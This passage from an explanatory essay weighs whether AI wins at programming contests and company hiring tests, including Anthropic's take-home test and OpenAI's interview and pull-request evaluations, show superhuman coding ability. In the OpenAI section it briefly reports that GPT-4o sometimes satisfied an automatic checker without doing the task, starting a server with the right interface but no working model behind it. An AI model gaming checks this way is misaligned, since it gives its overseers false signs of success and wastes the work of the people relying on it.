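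The benchmark's first results became a common argument against claims of superhuman ability. In the spring of 2025, no model solved any problem in the hard tier (rated above 3000). The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 53.5% of medium problems on a single attempt without tools. Its rating was 2116, but OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini when it could run code and make several attempts. If two contestants in the same pool had these ratings, the higher-rated one would be a 32-to-one favourite. But much of the gap came from the test conditions. Allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the rating of a weaker setting, o4-mini-medium, from 1793 to 2334.

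Zheng, Cheng and colleagues also had contest medallists compare 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms and 25 fewer in writing them out as code. The researchers concluded that the models' high performance came more from precise coding and tools than from better reasoning. That conclusion was reasonable for the 2025 models but is out of date for newer ones. Google DeepMind's page *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists a rating of 2887 for that model on the benchmark, up from 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro. By the Elo formula, a contestant rated 2116 should solve a problem of difficulty 3000 about 0.6% of the time, and one rated 2887 about 34%. When Ficek and colleagues ran the benchmark in 2026, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, solved 83.8% of the problems with one program each.

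### Whether unequal resources undermine the wins

The simplest reply to the complaint about resources is that results count, however the system produced them. Chess programs examine far more positions than any grandmaster, and nobody now discounts their wins for that reason. Someone who needs a hard algorithm has no reason to care whether the system discarded 1,799 programs to find it. This reply works for judging the system's output, but the buyer still has to pay for all those programs, and a method that relies on a judge's feedback won't do as well where there is no judge.

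Both limits have become much less important for contest problems since the summer of 2026. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard updated in October, covers three years of IOI tasks, including those of 2026. Each model works as a single agent that can write, run and test programs. It has no internet access and no way to submit, so it chooses when to stop, and the official grader scores its solution only afterward. This is close to the missing case in NVIDIA's figures, and in one respect harder than the students' contest, because the students could see their scores.

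Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both averaged 100%, which means they got full marks on the 2026 tasks too, where the best student had scored 498.27 out of 600. According to Vals AI, both models were trained before the 2026 tasks came out, so they could not have memorised the answers. Gemini averaged $5.31 and 24 minutes per test, and GPT-6 Astra averaged $6.50 and 32 minutes. Even if a "test" is just one task, either model could do a day's three tasks one after another in about an hour and a half for less than $20, which is less than it would cost to hire an IOI gold medallist for five hours.

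These agents still have advantages over a student. They generate text much faster than a person can write, and the price of a single test hardly reflects the enormous sums their developers spent on training them. But it's hard to attribute the scores to 760 chips and thousands of discarded programs when one agent does better without them. Within about three months of the olympiad, beating its top score no longer required a data centre's worth of attempts. The newer models are stronger than NVIDIA's, though, so the comparison doesn't show the same system becoming cheaper.

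Extra attempts alone also don't explain how an AI can solve problems that defeat every finalist. Repeated attempts help a lot when each has a 5% chance of success, but hardly at all when the chance is tiny. With a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, 10,000 independent attempts would succeed only about 1% of the time. The 2025 results from *LiveCodeBench Pro* fit this pattern. Ten attempts improved o4-mini's results on easier problems but left it at zero in the hard tier. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system solved two problems at AtCoder in 2026 that no human finalist solved. To do that, the system must have had a reasonable chance of finding the ideas, or a way of building on its failures.

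The human side also had several attempts at those problems. Twelve of the world's best contestants had seven hours to work on them, and a success by any one contestant would have counted as a human solution. Similarly, the "top human score" at the IOI is the best of nearly 400, selected after everyone has finished. The human result that an AI system has to beat therefore already includes some of the luck that the system gets from making many attempts.

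The contests still support the narrow claim that, under contest rules, AI systems solve more problems in the time allowed than the best people do. On IOI tasks, they no longer need unusual resources to do so. Showing that AI reasons more efficiently, or gets further than a top contestant on the same number of tries, would require a contest that limits resources and tries, and none of these did.

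## Whether contest skill carries over to software engineering

The broad claim that AI has superhuman coding ability assumes that contest skill carries over to software engineering, where much of the work is changing large programs that other people wrote.

The best-known test of AI on engineering tasks is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from real Python projects. The model gets a copy of the project and a report of a bug or missing feature, and must write a change that passes the tests. The benchmark has flaws, including that 46% of its tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*). Even so, its tasks are much closer to an engineer's work than contest problems are.

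### The case for transfer

OpenAI describes its contest winners as general-purpose reasoning models, and some of what they do in contests would be useful elsewhere. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that when a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs. It learned to do this during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, without being told to by OpenAI's engineers. An engineer who speeds up part of a payroll system can check the new code against the old in much the same way.

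OpenAI also tested its models on SWE-bench Verified and on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 small projects that involve building features across several files. Astra gives the model no sample tests, so contest tactics that depend on them don't work there.

| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified, gain over the model above | HackerRank Astra, solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | – | 51% |
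| o1-preview | 1258 | 8.1 points | 61% |
| o1 | 1673 | 8.6 points | 64% |
| o3 | 2724 | 22.8 points | – |

The biggest jump in contest rating came with the biggest jump on SWE-benchVerified. OpenAI concluded that better reasoning helps with real software tasks as well as contests. The results fit that conclusion, but the models differ in many other ways too. For instance, OpenAI trained o3 with far more computing power than o1, which could have improved both scores separately.

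OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1 further on hard programming problems, which raised its Codeforces rating from 1673 to 1807 even without the special rules for choosing submissions. A SWE-bench score for o1-ioi could have helped show whether this training also improved its software engineering, but OpenAI's paper gives engineering results only for the general models.

A broader argument for transfer is that AI models' scores on very different tests tend to rise together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how various benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The median for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, was 0.68, not much lower than the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category.

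According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single weighted sum of models' benchmark scores accounts for about half of the variation in those scores. Every benchmark has a positive weight, including 0.28 for competition mathematics and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, so a model that is good at one of these tends to be good at the other. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that its benchmarks are more strongly related than people currently assume when reporting results. The leaderboard tests knowledge and reasoning but not software engineering, so this finding supports a common ability but doesn't show that engineering depends on it.

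### Why scores can rise together without transfer

AI models' scores on programming contests and engineering tests can rise together simply because newer models generally have more computing power and better data behind them, which improves their scores on almost everything. Similarly, taller children in a primary school know more words because they are older, but within a single class, height is a poor predictor of vocabulary.

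Suppose a model's contest score is t + a and its engineering score is t + b. Here t is general progress, which depends only on the release date, while a and b are the model's particular strengths in contests and engineering, which are unrelated to each other and to the date. If the standard deviation of t is twice that of a and of b, the correlation between the two scores is 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8. Among models released in the same month, t is the same and the correlation is zero. So a correlation even higher than Epoch AI's 0.73 could arise even if being better at contests than other models of its time did not predict how good a model is at engineering.

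Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

Comparing models released at about the same time removes most of this effect, and choosing models of the same size removes the advantage that larger models have at most tasks. If the models that do better in contests still tend to do better at engineering, contest skill itself provides some information about engineering skill. An experiment would be better evidence. Developers would train one copy of a model on contest problems, leave another copy unchanged, and test both on engineering.

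The correlation across years is still useful for forecasting. As long as developers keep improving their models at both kinds of work, next year's contest winners will probably be better engineers than this year's, whatever the reason. That is almost enough to support the indicator claim, but not the broad claim, which is about how good today's winner already is.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Scores rise together in both cases. A contest win would be good evidence of engineering skill if the deep explanation is right, but would mainly show that the developer had worked on contest ability if the contingent one is.

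Some evidence supports the contingent explanation. After removing the common factor, Epoch AI found a weaker second pattern. The five models at one end, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, are relatively good at agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. GPT-5, which solved 11 of the 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, is at the opposite end. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and did not get exceptional mathematics as a by-product. However, the pattern is only borderline significant. It also describes a model's strengths relative to its overall level, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is worse at agentic tasks than an older Claude.

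### Nemotron-Cascade 2

Nemotron-Cascade 2, a small NVIDIA model from March 2026, can be compared with a rival of nearly the same date and size. The NVIDIA model has 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only about 3 billion of them at each step of writing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that it scored 439 points on the IOI 2025 tasks, about one point above the gold threshold, and solved ten of the 12 problems from the 2025 ICPC World Finals. Its closest rival, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, came out in late February and also uses about 3 billion parameters at a time. The table adds Nemotron-3-Super, a larger NVIDIA model also from March, which uses 12 billion.

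| Test | Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Nemotron-3-Super | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025, out of 600 | 439 | – | 349 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.2% | 78.7% | 74.6% |
| Estimated Codeforces rating | 2320 | 2212 | 2181 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50.2% | 60.5% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.1% | 31.0% | 40.5% |

LiveCodeBench consists of contest-style problems. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that a model carries out from a command line, such as configuring a system or debugging software. Of the three models, Nemotron-Cascade 2 ranks first and Qwen last on both LiveCodeBench and the Codeforces estimate. The order is reversed on the other two benchmarks, where Qwen leads Nemotron-Cascade 2 by 19 points.

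The IOI score depended heavily on repeated attempts. NVIDIA allowed up to 50 rounds on each subtask, with 40 programs per round, and fed the judge's verdicts back to the model. When Ficek and colleagues scored single programs on the same tasks, Nemotron-Cascade 2 got only 37.2% of the points, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the successor to Qwen3.5, got 40.8%. But Nemotron-Cascade 2 also beat Qwen3.5 on LiveCodeBench, where the score is the average success rate of single attempts, so the reversal doesn't depend on the IOI result.

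The engineering scores may be less comparable than they look, because Yang and colleagues used other developers' official figures where these existed. A better harness might explain some of Qwen's lead, but the harness would need a very large effect to explain 19 points on each of two benchmarks.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 lost even though NVIDIA had trained it on about half a million software engineering examples, followed by reinforcement learning on similar tasks. But its training also included about 4.2 million worked solutions to contest problems, roughly eight times the number of engineering examples. Yang and colleagues think the model needs more reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, as well as initial training that gives it more knowledge.

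In NVIDIA's results, Nemotron-Cascade 2 beats Nemotron-3-Nano by 19 points on LiveCodeBench and 11 on SWE-bench Verified. The two started from the same initial model but had different later training. This comparison looks more favourable to transfer, but NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 for both contests and software engineering, so we can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from contest practice.

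The reversal shows that contest results can rank two models of similar date and size in the wrong order for engineering, by a wide margin, and that a system can reach IOI gold while being mediocre at engineering even among small models. Before seeing such a case, it was reasonable to think that any system able to solve those problems would also be good at fixing bugs.

The comparison between Nemotron-Cascade 2 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B doesn't prove that contest training is useless for engineering, because Nemotron-Cascade 2 might have done even worse on SWE-bench Verified without that training. The comparison is also weak evidence about the strongest models. Neither model is at the frontier, and a small model may have to give up some of one skill to gain another, while a much larger model could have both. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that OpenAI's AtCoder winner is excellent at engineering.

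NVIDIA's IOI 2026 system outscored the top contestant, so it would be a better test of whether contest skill carries over to software engineering than a model that barely reached gold. But Ficek and colleagues report no software engineering scores for it and caution that their findings may not generalise beyond competitive programming.

### What happens when developers train for one skill

Training experiments are better evidence about cause than rankings are. The first *Nemotron-Cascade* model is close to the experiment OpenAI could have run with o1-ioi, because NVIDIA trained it with reinforcement learning one subject at a time. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 30.2% on SWE-bench Verified and the 14-billion version scored 34.5%. After training on human feedback, instruction following, mathematics and contest programming, but before any reinforcement learning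 on software engineering, they scored 33.3% and 39.6%.

The gains are therefore 3.1 and 5.1 points, and contest practice may account for only part of them. For example, the human feedback stage made the models less repetitive and long-winded, which helps with almost any task. The result suggests that some contest skill carries over to software engineering, but not nearly enough to make a contest-winning model a top engineer.

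One reason may be that contests leave out a large part of an engineer's work. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted the actions of AI agents on three kinds of software task into reasoning, exploring the project, running existing code, writing the solution and checking it. Exploring the project made up the largest share. For example, an agent fixing a wrong invoice total must first find which of perhaps a thousand files computes it. In a contest, the problem statement contains everything the program needs to deal with.

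Xie and colleagues found that training on short, self-contained programs did not transfer well to work on whole projects. Exercises such as finding a function from its description, or tracing which other functions it calls, worked better. Exercises like these raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 25.4 points, although none of them involved fixing a reported bug. The models in the study were fairly weak and were learning to imitate a stronger one. A frontier model that can already navigate a large project might benefit more from the reasoning it learns from contest problems.

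Shibaev and colleagues tested whether skill transfers the other way, from software engineering to contests, using seven models that developers had trained for tasks like those in SWE-bench. The training had raised the models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 points, but on LiveCodeBench two did slightly better than before and five did worse. DeepSWE-Preview, for example, rose from 23.0% to 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified and fell from 61.0% to 60.1% on LiveCodeBench. Changes of a point or two are probably noise, since each model had only one attempt per problem. But if a single ability determined both scores, a 19-point gain on one should have come with a clear gain on the other.

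This is stronger evidence against the deep explanation than Epoch AI's second pattern, because each comparison starts from a single model. It doesn't apply equally well to all training, though, since the seven developers were aiming at one kind of test. Shibaev and colleagues accept that benchmarks distinguish models whose overall abilities differ widely, but they object to using one benchmark to choose between models of similar ability, or to claim general coding ability for a model trained with that benchmark in mind.

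In other experiments, skills have carried over quite far. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes a model trained on long office tasks that involved many tools. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark similar to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%, although the training included no software engineering. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a large open model, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The model improved on all six engineering benchmarks they tried. On one that requires many hours of work on a complete system, it improved from solving one task in 20 to five in 20.

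Mehta and colleagues also examined how training had changed the model. On one benchmark, the untrained model's failures were mostly near misses, and half of the failed attempts passed at least 86% of the tests for the new feature. The model often missed a requirement or broke something that used to work. After training, it covered the specification more fully and checked its own results better. The researchers concluded that the model had learned a way of finishing work rather than new facts about programming.

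Office tasks may help with software because both involve keeping track of many requirements over a long job, whereas the hard part of an algorithm problem is usually a single idea. This is only a guess, because neither study tried contest training for comparison. If it is right, whether a skill carries over depends more on how similar the work is than on whether both tasks involve code.

Pan and colleagues write that higher Codeforces ratings rarely translate directly into benefits for software development. They base this claim on earlier research and did not test it themselves, but the 2026 experiments mostly support it.

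### How much a win should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives the strength of a win as evidence. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the win would be in two cases:

P(win if superhuman in general) / P(win if not)

The odds of general superiority after the win are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 means the win is no evidence.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works. Suppose a system that is better than the best humans at programming in general would win a given contest 95% of the time. Suppose also that, before anyone had built a strong contest specialist, a system without that general superiority seemed to have only a 5% chance of winning. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.05 = 19. After a win, someone who started with a 10% belief in general superiority, or odds of 1 to 9, would have odds of 19 to 9, or about 68%.

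Once developers can build systems that win contests without being superhuman at other programming, the 5% is much too low. If it rises to 60%, the ratio falls to 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and the same person should raise their estimate from 10% to only 15%. The 0.95 stays the same because a generally superhuman system is as likely to win as before, but a win is weaker evidence of general ability when specialist systems often win too.

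| P(win if not superhuman in general) | A win multiplies the odds by | 10% becomes, after a win | A loss divides the odds by | 10% becomes, after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 68% | 19 | 0.6% |
| 0.30 | 3.2 | 26% | 14 | 0.8% |
| 0.60 | 1.6 | 15% | 8 | 1.4% |

Which row applies depends on how the developer built the winning system. For a system like NVIDIA's, which was trained specially for contests, 0.60 may be too low. For OpenAI's general-purpose winners, a figure nearer to 0.30 might be right, unless they too had a lot of practice on contest problems. At 0.30, their wins would be about twice as strong as evidence as they would be at 0.60.

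Designing algorithms is part of programming, so a system that is better than everyone at programming in general should hardly ever lose an algorithm contest. With the figures in the last row, the chance of losing is 5% for such a system and 40% for any other, so a loss divides the odds that a system is generally superior by eight. On these numbers, OpenAI's second place at AtCoder in 2025 was much stronger evidence against general superiority at that time than either of its 2026 wins was for it.

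This depends on the 95% being right. A system could be better than any engineer at ordinary software work and still lose a ten-hour optimisation contest to someone like Psyho, who had practised for years. If such a system's chance of winning were only 70%, a loss would multiply the odds of superhuman ability by 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, which is hardly any evidence against it.

Each further win does not multiply the odds by another 1.6. A specialist that has won one algorithm contest will probably win the next as well, so the second win multiplies the odds by a number close to 1.

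The calculation also groups together all systems that are not superhuman in general, from those that can barely fix a bug to those almost as good as the best engineers. A general-purpose model that wins is much less likely to be at the weak end of that group, because scores on different tests tend to rise together over the years. A win can therefore be good evidence that a model is a far better engineer than its predecessors, which supports the indicator claim, but it hardly changes the odds that the model is already better than every human engineer.

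## What company engineering tests measure and how AI scored

Hiring tests are usually closer to an engineer's job than contests are, so a win on a hiring test should be better evidence that AI is superhuman at coding in general than a win at AtCoder. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their models' results on tests they wrote for their own applicants.

### Anthropic's take-home test

Anthropic's test is for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on particular hardware. Training a large model uses thousands of expensive chips, so even a small gain in speed saves a lot of money. Tristan Hume, a lead on the performance team, writes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that in November 2023 Anthropic was about to train a new model and had too few of these engineers. After a post on Twitter attracted more promising candidates than the company could interview, he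 spent two weeks designing a take-home test to pick out the best.

Applicants had four hours, worked in their own editor with nobody watching, and could use AI tools, which Anthropic normally forbids in take-home tests. Hume wanted a task that resembled the job, required no specialist knowledge, and was deep enough that even strong applicants would not finish it. It also had to give people many chances to show their ability, so that a good applicant who missed one clever idea would not fail.

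The test uses a Python simulator of an imaginary accelerator, a chip built for the heavy arithmetic that AI needs. The applicant receives a slow but correct program for this chip and has to rewrite it to produce the same results in fewer clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. The score is the number of cycles, so lower is better. The simulator counts them exactly, and the result doesn't depend on the speed of the applicant's computer or a grader's judgment.

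The program moves a batch of items down a tree, in which each node holds a value and branches to two nodes below. In each round, it scrambles each item's value together with the value at the item's current node and uses the result to choose the left or right branch. An item that passes the bottom starts again at the top. The version that Anthropic later released has 256 items and 16 rounds, or 4,096 steps, according to a guide on the documentation site Mintlify. The starting code takes 147,734 cycles, or about 36 per step.

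Most of that time is wasted because the starting code runs one operation at a time on a chip that can run many at once. In a single cycle, the chip can do 12 ordinary arithmetic operations, six vector operations (each does the same calculation on eight numbers at once), two loads from memory, two stores and one flow-control operation, such as a jump to another part of the program (sambhavg, 2026, *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*).

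An applicant can therefore start by handling the 256 items as 32 groups of eight. The next gain comes from packing each cycle with operations that don't depend on each other. While the arithmetic units scramble the values of one group, the loading units can fetch the node values for another. The programmer has to plan what every unit does in every cycle, because the chip doesn't schedule this itself. The programmer also has to choose which data to keep in a small, fast memory. In the first version of the test, applicants could also divide the work among several processor cores, and they had to find and fix a bug before they could begin.

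These methods eventually reach a limit set by how fast the processor can load data from memory. The items are scattered over the tree, so each look-up normally needs its own load, and 4,096 loads at two per cycle take at least 2,048 cycles, however efficient the rest of the program is. To go lower, the programmer must use the structure of the problem to reduce the number of loads. Near the top of the tree, for instance, there are only a few nodes, so one load can serve many items.

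According to Hume, the test worked well on human applicants. About 1,000 people took it in its first year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance team. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, with high scores but little on their CVs. One applicant from the first batch, who scored far above the rest, joined in February 2024 and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. The bug was an overflow of 32-bit integers, a mistake that programming contestants also make.

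### Two redesigns

By May 2025, more than half of applicants would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost all applicants' four-hour results.

The problem still had more depth than anyone could explore in four hours. Hume used Opus 4 to find where it began to struggle, then started the second version from that point. According to Mintlify, the new starting code took 18,532 cycles, about eight times as fast as the original. Hume also added features to the machine and removed the multiple cores, since Claude had already solved that part. The second version depended more on clever ideas and less on debugging and writing a lot of code.

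Hume cut the limit from four hours to two at the same time, because applicants had trouble finding four free hours, which was delaying hiring by weeks. The change was not meant to make the test harder for AI, and it may have favoured AI, because people typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem before they improve anything.

The second version lasted several months. Hume then watched an early copy of Claude Opus 4.5 work on it in Claude Code. In less than an hour, the model made the standard improvements and reached the passing score. It then stopped because it had concluded, as most people do, that memory speed made further progress impossible. After Hume told it the achievable cycle count, it found a way around the limit, and by the end of the second hour it had matched the best score any person had achieved in that time.

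Knowing that a better solution exists helps a lot, because it gives the solver a reason to keep trying, and applicants did not get this hint. But Hume told the model only how low the count could go, not how to get there.

Some colleagues suggested banning AI from the test, but Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce and wanted applicants to work as they would on the job. Others proposed passing only applicants who clearly beat Claude Code working on its own. Hume worried that Claude works so fast that applicants trying to direct it would always be catching up, and might do best to just watch.

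Hume instead designed a new problem, based on a difficult piece of real work at Anthropic. It involved transposing a table of data (swapping its rows and columns) without several operations needing the same part of memory at once. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by reorganising the whole computation so that the table did not need transposing, an approach Hume had not considered. Hume changed the problem to rule this out, but the model solved the new version when given a larger budget for reasoning. Many engineers have written about this kind of problem, and Hume concluded that Claude had learned from a great deal of their experience.

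The third version no longer resembles the job. Applicants solve puzzles in a tiny, awkward programming language, using as few instructions as possible. The puzzles were inspired by video games in which a player has to fit a program into about ten instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle that Hume tried, and Hume's colleagues confirmed that people who had not designed the test could outperform the model. Early scores agreed well with the quality of applicants' past work. But Opus 4.5's failure is weak evidence of how common such weaknesses are, because Hume was looking for a problem on which it would fail. The second version was similarly biased against Opus 4, yet the next models beat it within a few months.

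### What the launch claim compared

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it announced that the model had "scored higher than any human candidate ever" within the two-hour limit. According to a footnote in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the result came from parallel test-time compute, in which the system makes several attempts and selects from them. Hume later published the cycle counts of several runs, which can be compared with scores on the two-hour version.

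| Cycles | Model | Time | How the model worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | Test-time compute harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 2 hours | Casual session in Claude Code |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | Test-time compute harness |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours | Test-time compute |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | Test-time compute harness |
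| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours | Improved harness |

In a single Claude Code session, the model reached 1,790 cycles, about the same as the best two-hour human score. The launch claim therefore probably rests on the run that reached 1,579, about 12% fewer, where extra attempts put the model ahead. Extra attempts are especially useful on this test because the simulator counts cycles, which makes it easy to choose the fastest correct program. The harness also made a large difference. Another nine and a half hours in the original harness reduced the count from 1,579 to 1,487, and the improved harness brought it down to 1,363 with the same model.

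The footnote also says that without a time limit, the model, working in Claude Code, "matched the best-ever human candidate", and VentureBeat reported this in almost the same words. Anthropic appears to have lifted the limit only for the model and compared it with the best person under the two-hour limit, since Hume's list puts the Claude Code result level with the best human performance in two hours. When both sides had unlimited time, people were still ahead at the launch. Hume writes that the fastest human solution ever submitted was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, even with extensive test-time compute.

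"Ever" also covers a shorter period than readers may assume. Anthropic introduced the two-hour version after Opus 4 beat the first one in the spring of 2025, so the record that Opus 4.5 broke was at most about six months old. Most of the roughly 1,000 people who had taken the test by then had worked on the four-hour version, which had different starting code.

The person who held the record had also relied heavily on Claude 4. Anthropic was therefore comparing several attempts by its new model with one attempt by a person directing an older model, and the result doesn't show how well the best applicant would have done alone. This makes the win more impressive in one way, because a skilled person with AI help is presumably a stronger opponent than one without it. But the published figures don't show whether a person working with Opus 4.5 does better than Opus 4.5 alone, which an employer choosing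 between an engineer and the model would want to know. Hume suspected that a person could add little within two hours, because they would spend most of that time keeping up with the model.

### Scores since Anthropic released the test

Anthropic published the test for anyone to try with unlimited time, and invited people who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code and a CV. In February 2026, sambhavg reported reaching 1,218, well below Opus 4.5's best of 1,363. Tejo, in *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge*, describes starting without understanding the terms in the problem, learning from an AI chatbot, and finishing at 1,474. That score narrowly qualified for the invitation, so a beginner with AI help and no deadline could reach a level that Anthropic had set to find exceptional engineers.

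Later models have improved a lot. The investment firm Paradigm runs a public leaderboard for the test, and its *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists some AI runs for reference. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1,378 cycles in a single three-hour run, close to what Opus 4.5 had managed after many hours in the improved harness. GLM 5.2, the Chinese model that also did well on contest problems, reached 1,990 in three hours and 1,404 after 48 hours of repeated work. Claude Fable 5 reached 999 in four hours, 18% fewer cycles than sambhavg needed. At 999 cycles, the program completes about four of the 4,096 steps per cycle, while the original code needed 36 cycles per step.

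Fable 5's score removes two of the objections to the 2025 claim, since it came from one run without a special harness and beats at least some people who had no time limit. It doesn't settle whether AI has overtaken the best human solution, because Hume didn't give that solution's cycle count. Paradigm warns that its AI results are single runs that others may not be able to reproduce. Paradigm scores each leaderboard entry by the worst of nine runs on fresh random inputs and rejects programs that exploit the scoring software.

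Releasing the test also made scores on it harder to interpret. People have since published solutions and explanations, which newer models may have seen in training. That could explain part of the improvement from 1,363 to 999, although a model that had only memorised sambhavg's solution would have scored 1,218. The human scores are now just as unclear, because anyone on the leaderboard may have had a model do most of the work.

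### OpenAI's interview questions

OpenAI has tested its models on questions from its own interviews for research engineers, who build the software for AI experiments and run the experiments. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's abilities and risks, GPT-4o scored 95% on the coding questions when allowed 100 attempts at each (pass@100). It scored 61% on the multiple-choice questions, where OpenAI took the most common of 32 answers. It failed all ten trials on a selection of machine learning engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

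The 95% and zero figures count different things, so the contrast between them doesn't establish that a model can pass the interview and be useless at the job. If the coding questions were all equally hard, a model with only a 3% chance of success per attempt would score 95% if given 100 attempts at each. A model with the same 3% chance on METR's tasks would fail ten trials in a row about three times out of four. The figures alone would therefore be compatible with equal ability on both sets of tasks.

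OpenAI found better evidence of a gap when it gave GPT-4o longer tasks, such as setting up a server that runs another AI model. These tasks exposed weaknesses that an interview question asking for a single function would have missed. The model usually completed some of the steps but lost a lot of time on simple mistakes. In a few attempts it satisfied the automatic checker without doing the task. In one of these, it started a server with the right interface but did not connect it to the AI model that was supposed to produce the answers.

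By February 2025, OpenAI's set of interview questions had 18 coding problems and 97 multiple-choice questions. The *Deep Research System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a model built to do research on the internet scored 79% on the coding problems and 78% on the multiple-choice questions when allowed to browse. OpenAI acknowledged that some questions might have leaked online, but found that internet access barely changed the multiple-choice score and lowered the coding score. Two months later, o3 and o4-mini got nearly all the coding problems right, and OpenAI described that part of the evaluation as saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to tell models apart.

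OpenAI did not conclude that its models could replace research engineers. In both 2025 reports, it noted that an interview question takes about an hour, while real machine learning research takes from a month to more than a year, so a strong interview doesn't necessarily mean a model can do longer work. Employers accept the same gap when they interview people, but they can also look at an applicant's work over several years.

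The interview scores are also weaker evidence of superhuman ability than the take-home results, because OpenAI published no applicants' scores to compare them with. A model with a near-perfect result on 18 problems would pass this part of the interview, but the people OpenAI hires pass it too, so the result can't show that the model is better than they are.

### From interview questions to internal code changes

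OpenAI's second evaluation was closer to an engineer's job. It worked like SWE-bench Verified but used pull requests (changes a programmer proposes to a shared body of code) from OpenAI's own employees. Hidden tests checked the model's version of each change, but in the interview evaluation OpenAI treated the tests as information available to the model. Hiding the tests makes the task more realistic because engineers seldom have a complete set before they start.

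OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were almost perfect on the interview coding problems but completed only 44% and 39% of the pull requests. OpenAI ran both evaluations on the same models at the same time and scored each pull request as a success or failure on one attempt, so this comparison avoids the flaw in the GPT-4o figures. The interview scores had greatly overstated how much of OpenAI's everyday coding the models could do.

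By the time it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI had dropped the interview questions from its tests of whether a model could speed up AI research. It kept the pull requests and added 20 problems from its own history that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. Models had to find the cause of each problem from the code, logs and experimental data. The best score was 2%, and it had risen to only 5.8% by the release of GPT-5.5 in 2026.

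Some of the problems turned out to be impossible under the test's conditions, so the low scores were weaker evidence than they had seemed that AI could not do the hard part of the work. OpenAI dropped the set when it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Developers' own tests can therefore make AI look worse than it is as well as better. OpenAI also replaced Monorepo-Bench, a newer collection of internal code changes, because models were starting to reach its ceiling. About 15 months earlier, o3 had failed most of the pull requests, a similar kind of task.

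Diagnosing problems has proved harder. OpenAI collected 41 real bugs from its research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%, and OpenAI found it less reliable on the bugs that had taken people longer. GPT-5.6 did meaningfully better but still solved only some of the difficult ones. A model of about the same strength helped OpenAI's AtCoder system beat every finalist at algorithm problems, yet a model that strong can still miss bugs that OpenAI's researchers found. The harness and extra computing power that system had at AtCoder might have helped with the bugs too.

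However, GPT-5.6 performed strongly at writing and speeding up programs for OpenAI's own chips. Anthropic's take-home test involves much the same work, but on a simulated chip. The GPT-5.6 result suggests that Claude's success was not specific to that test, and that models are generally good at speeding up programs when they can measure each change. They seem to be weaker when they first have to work out what is wrong.

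### How much the hiring tests show

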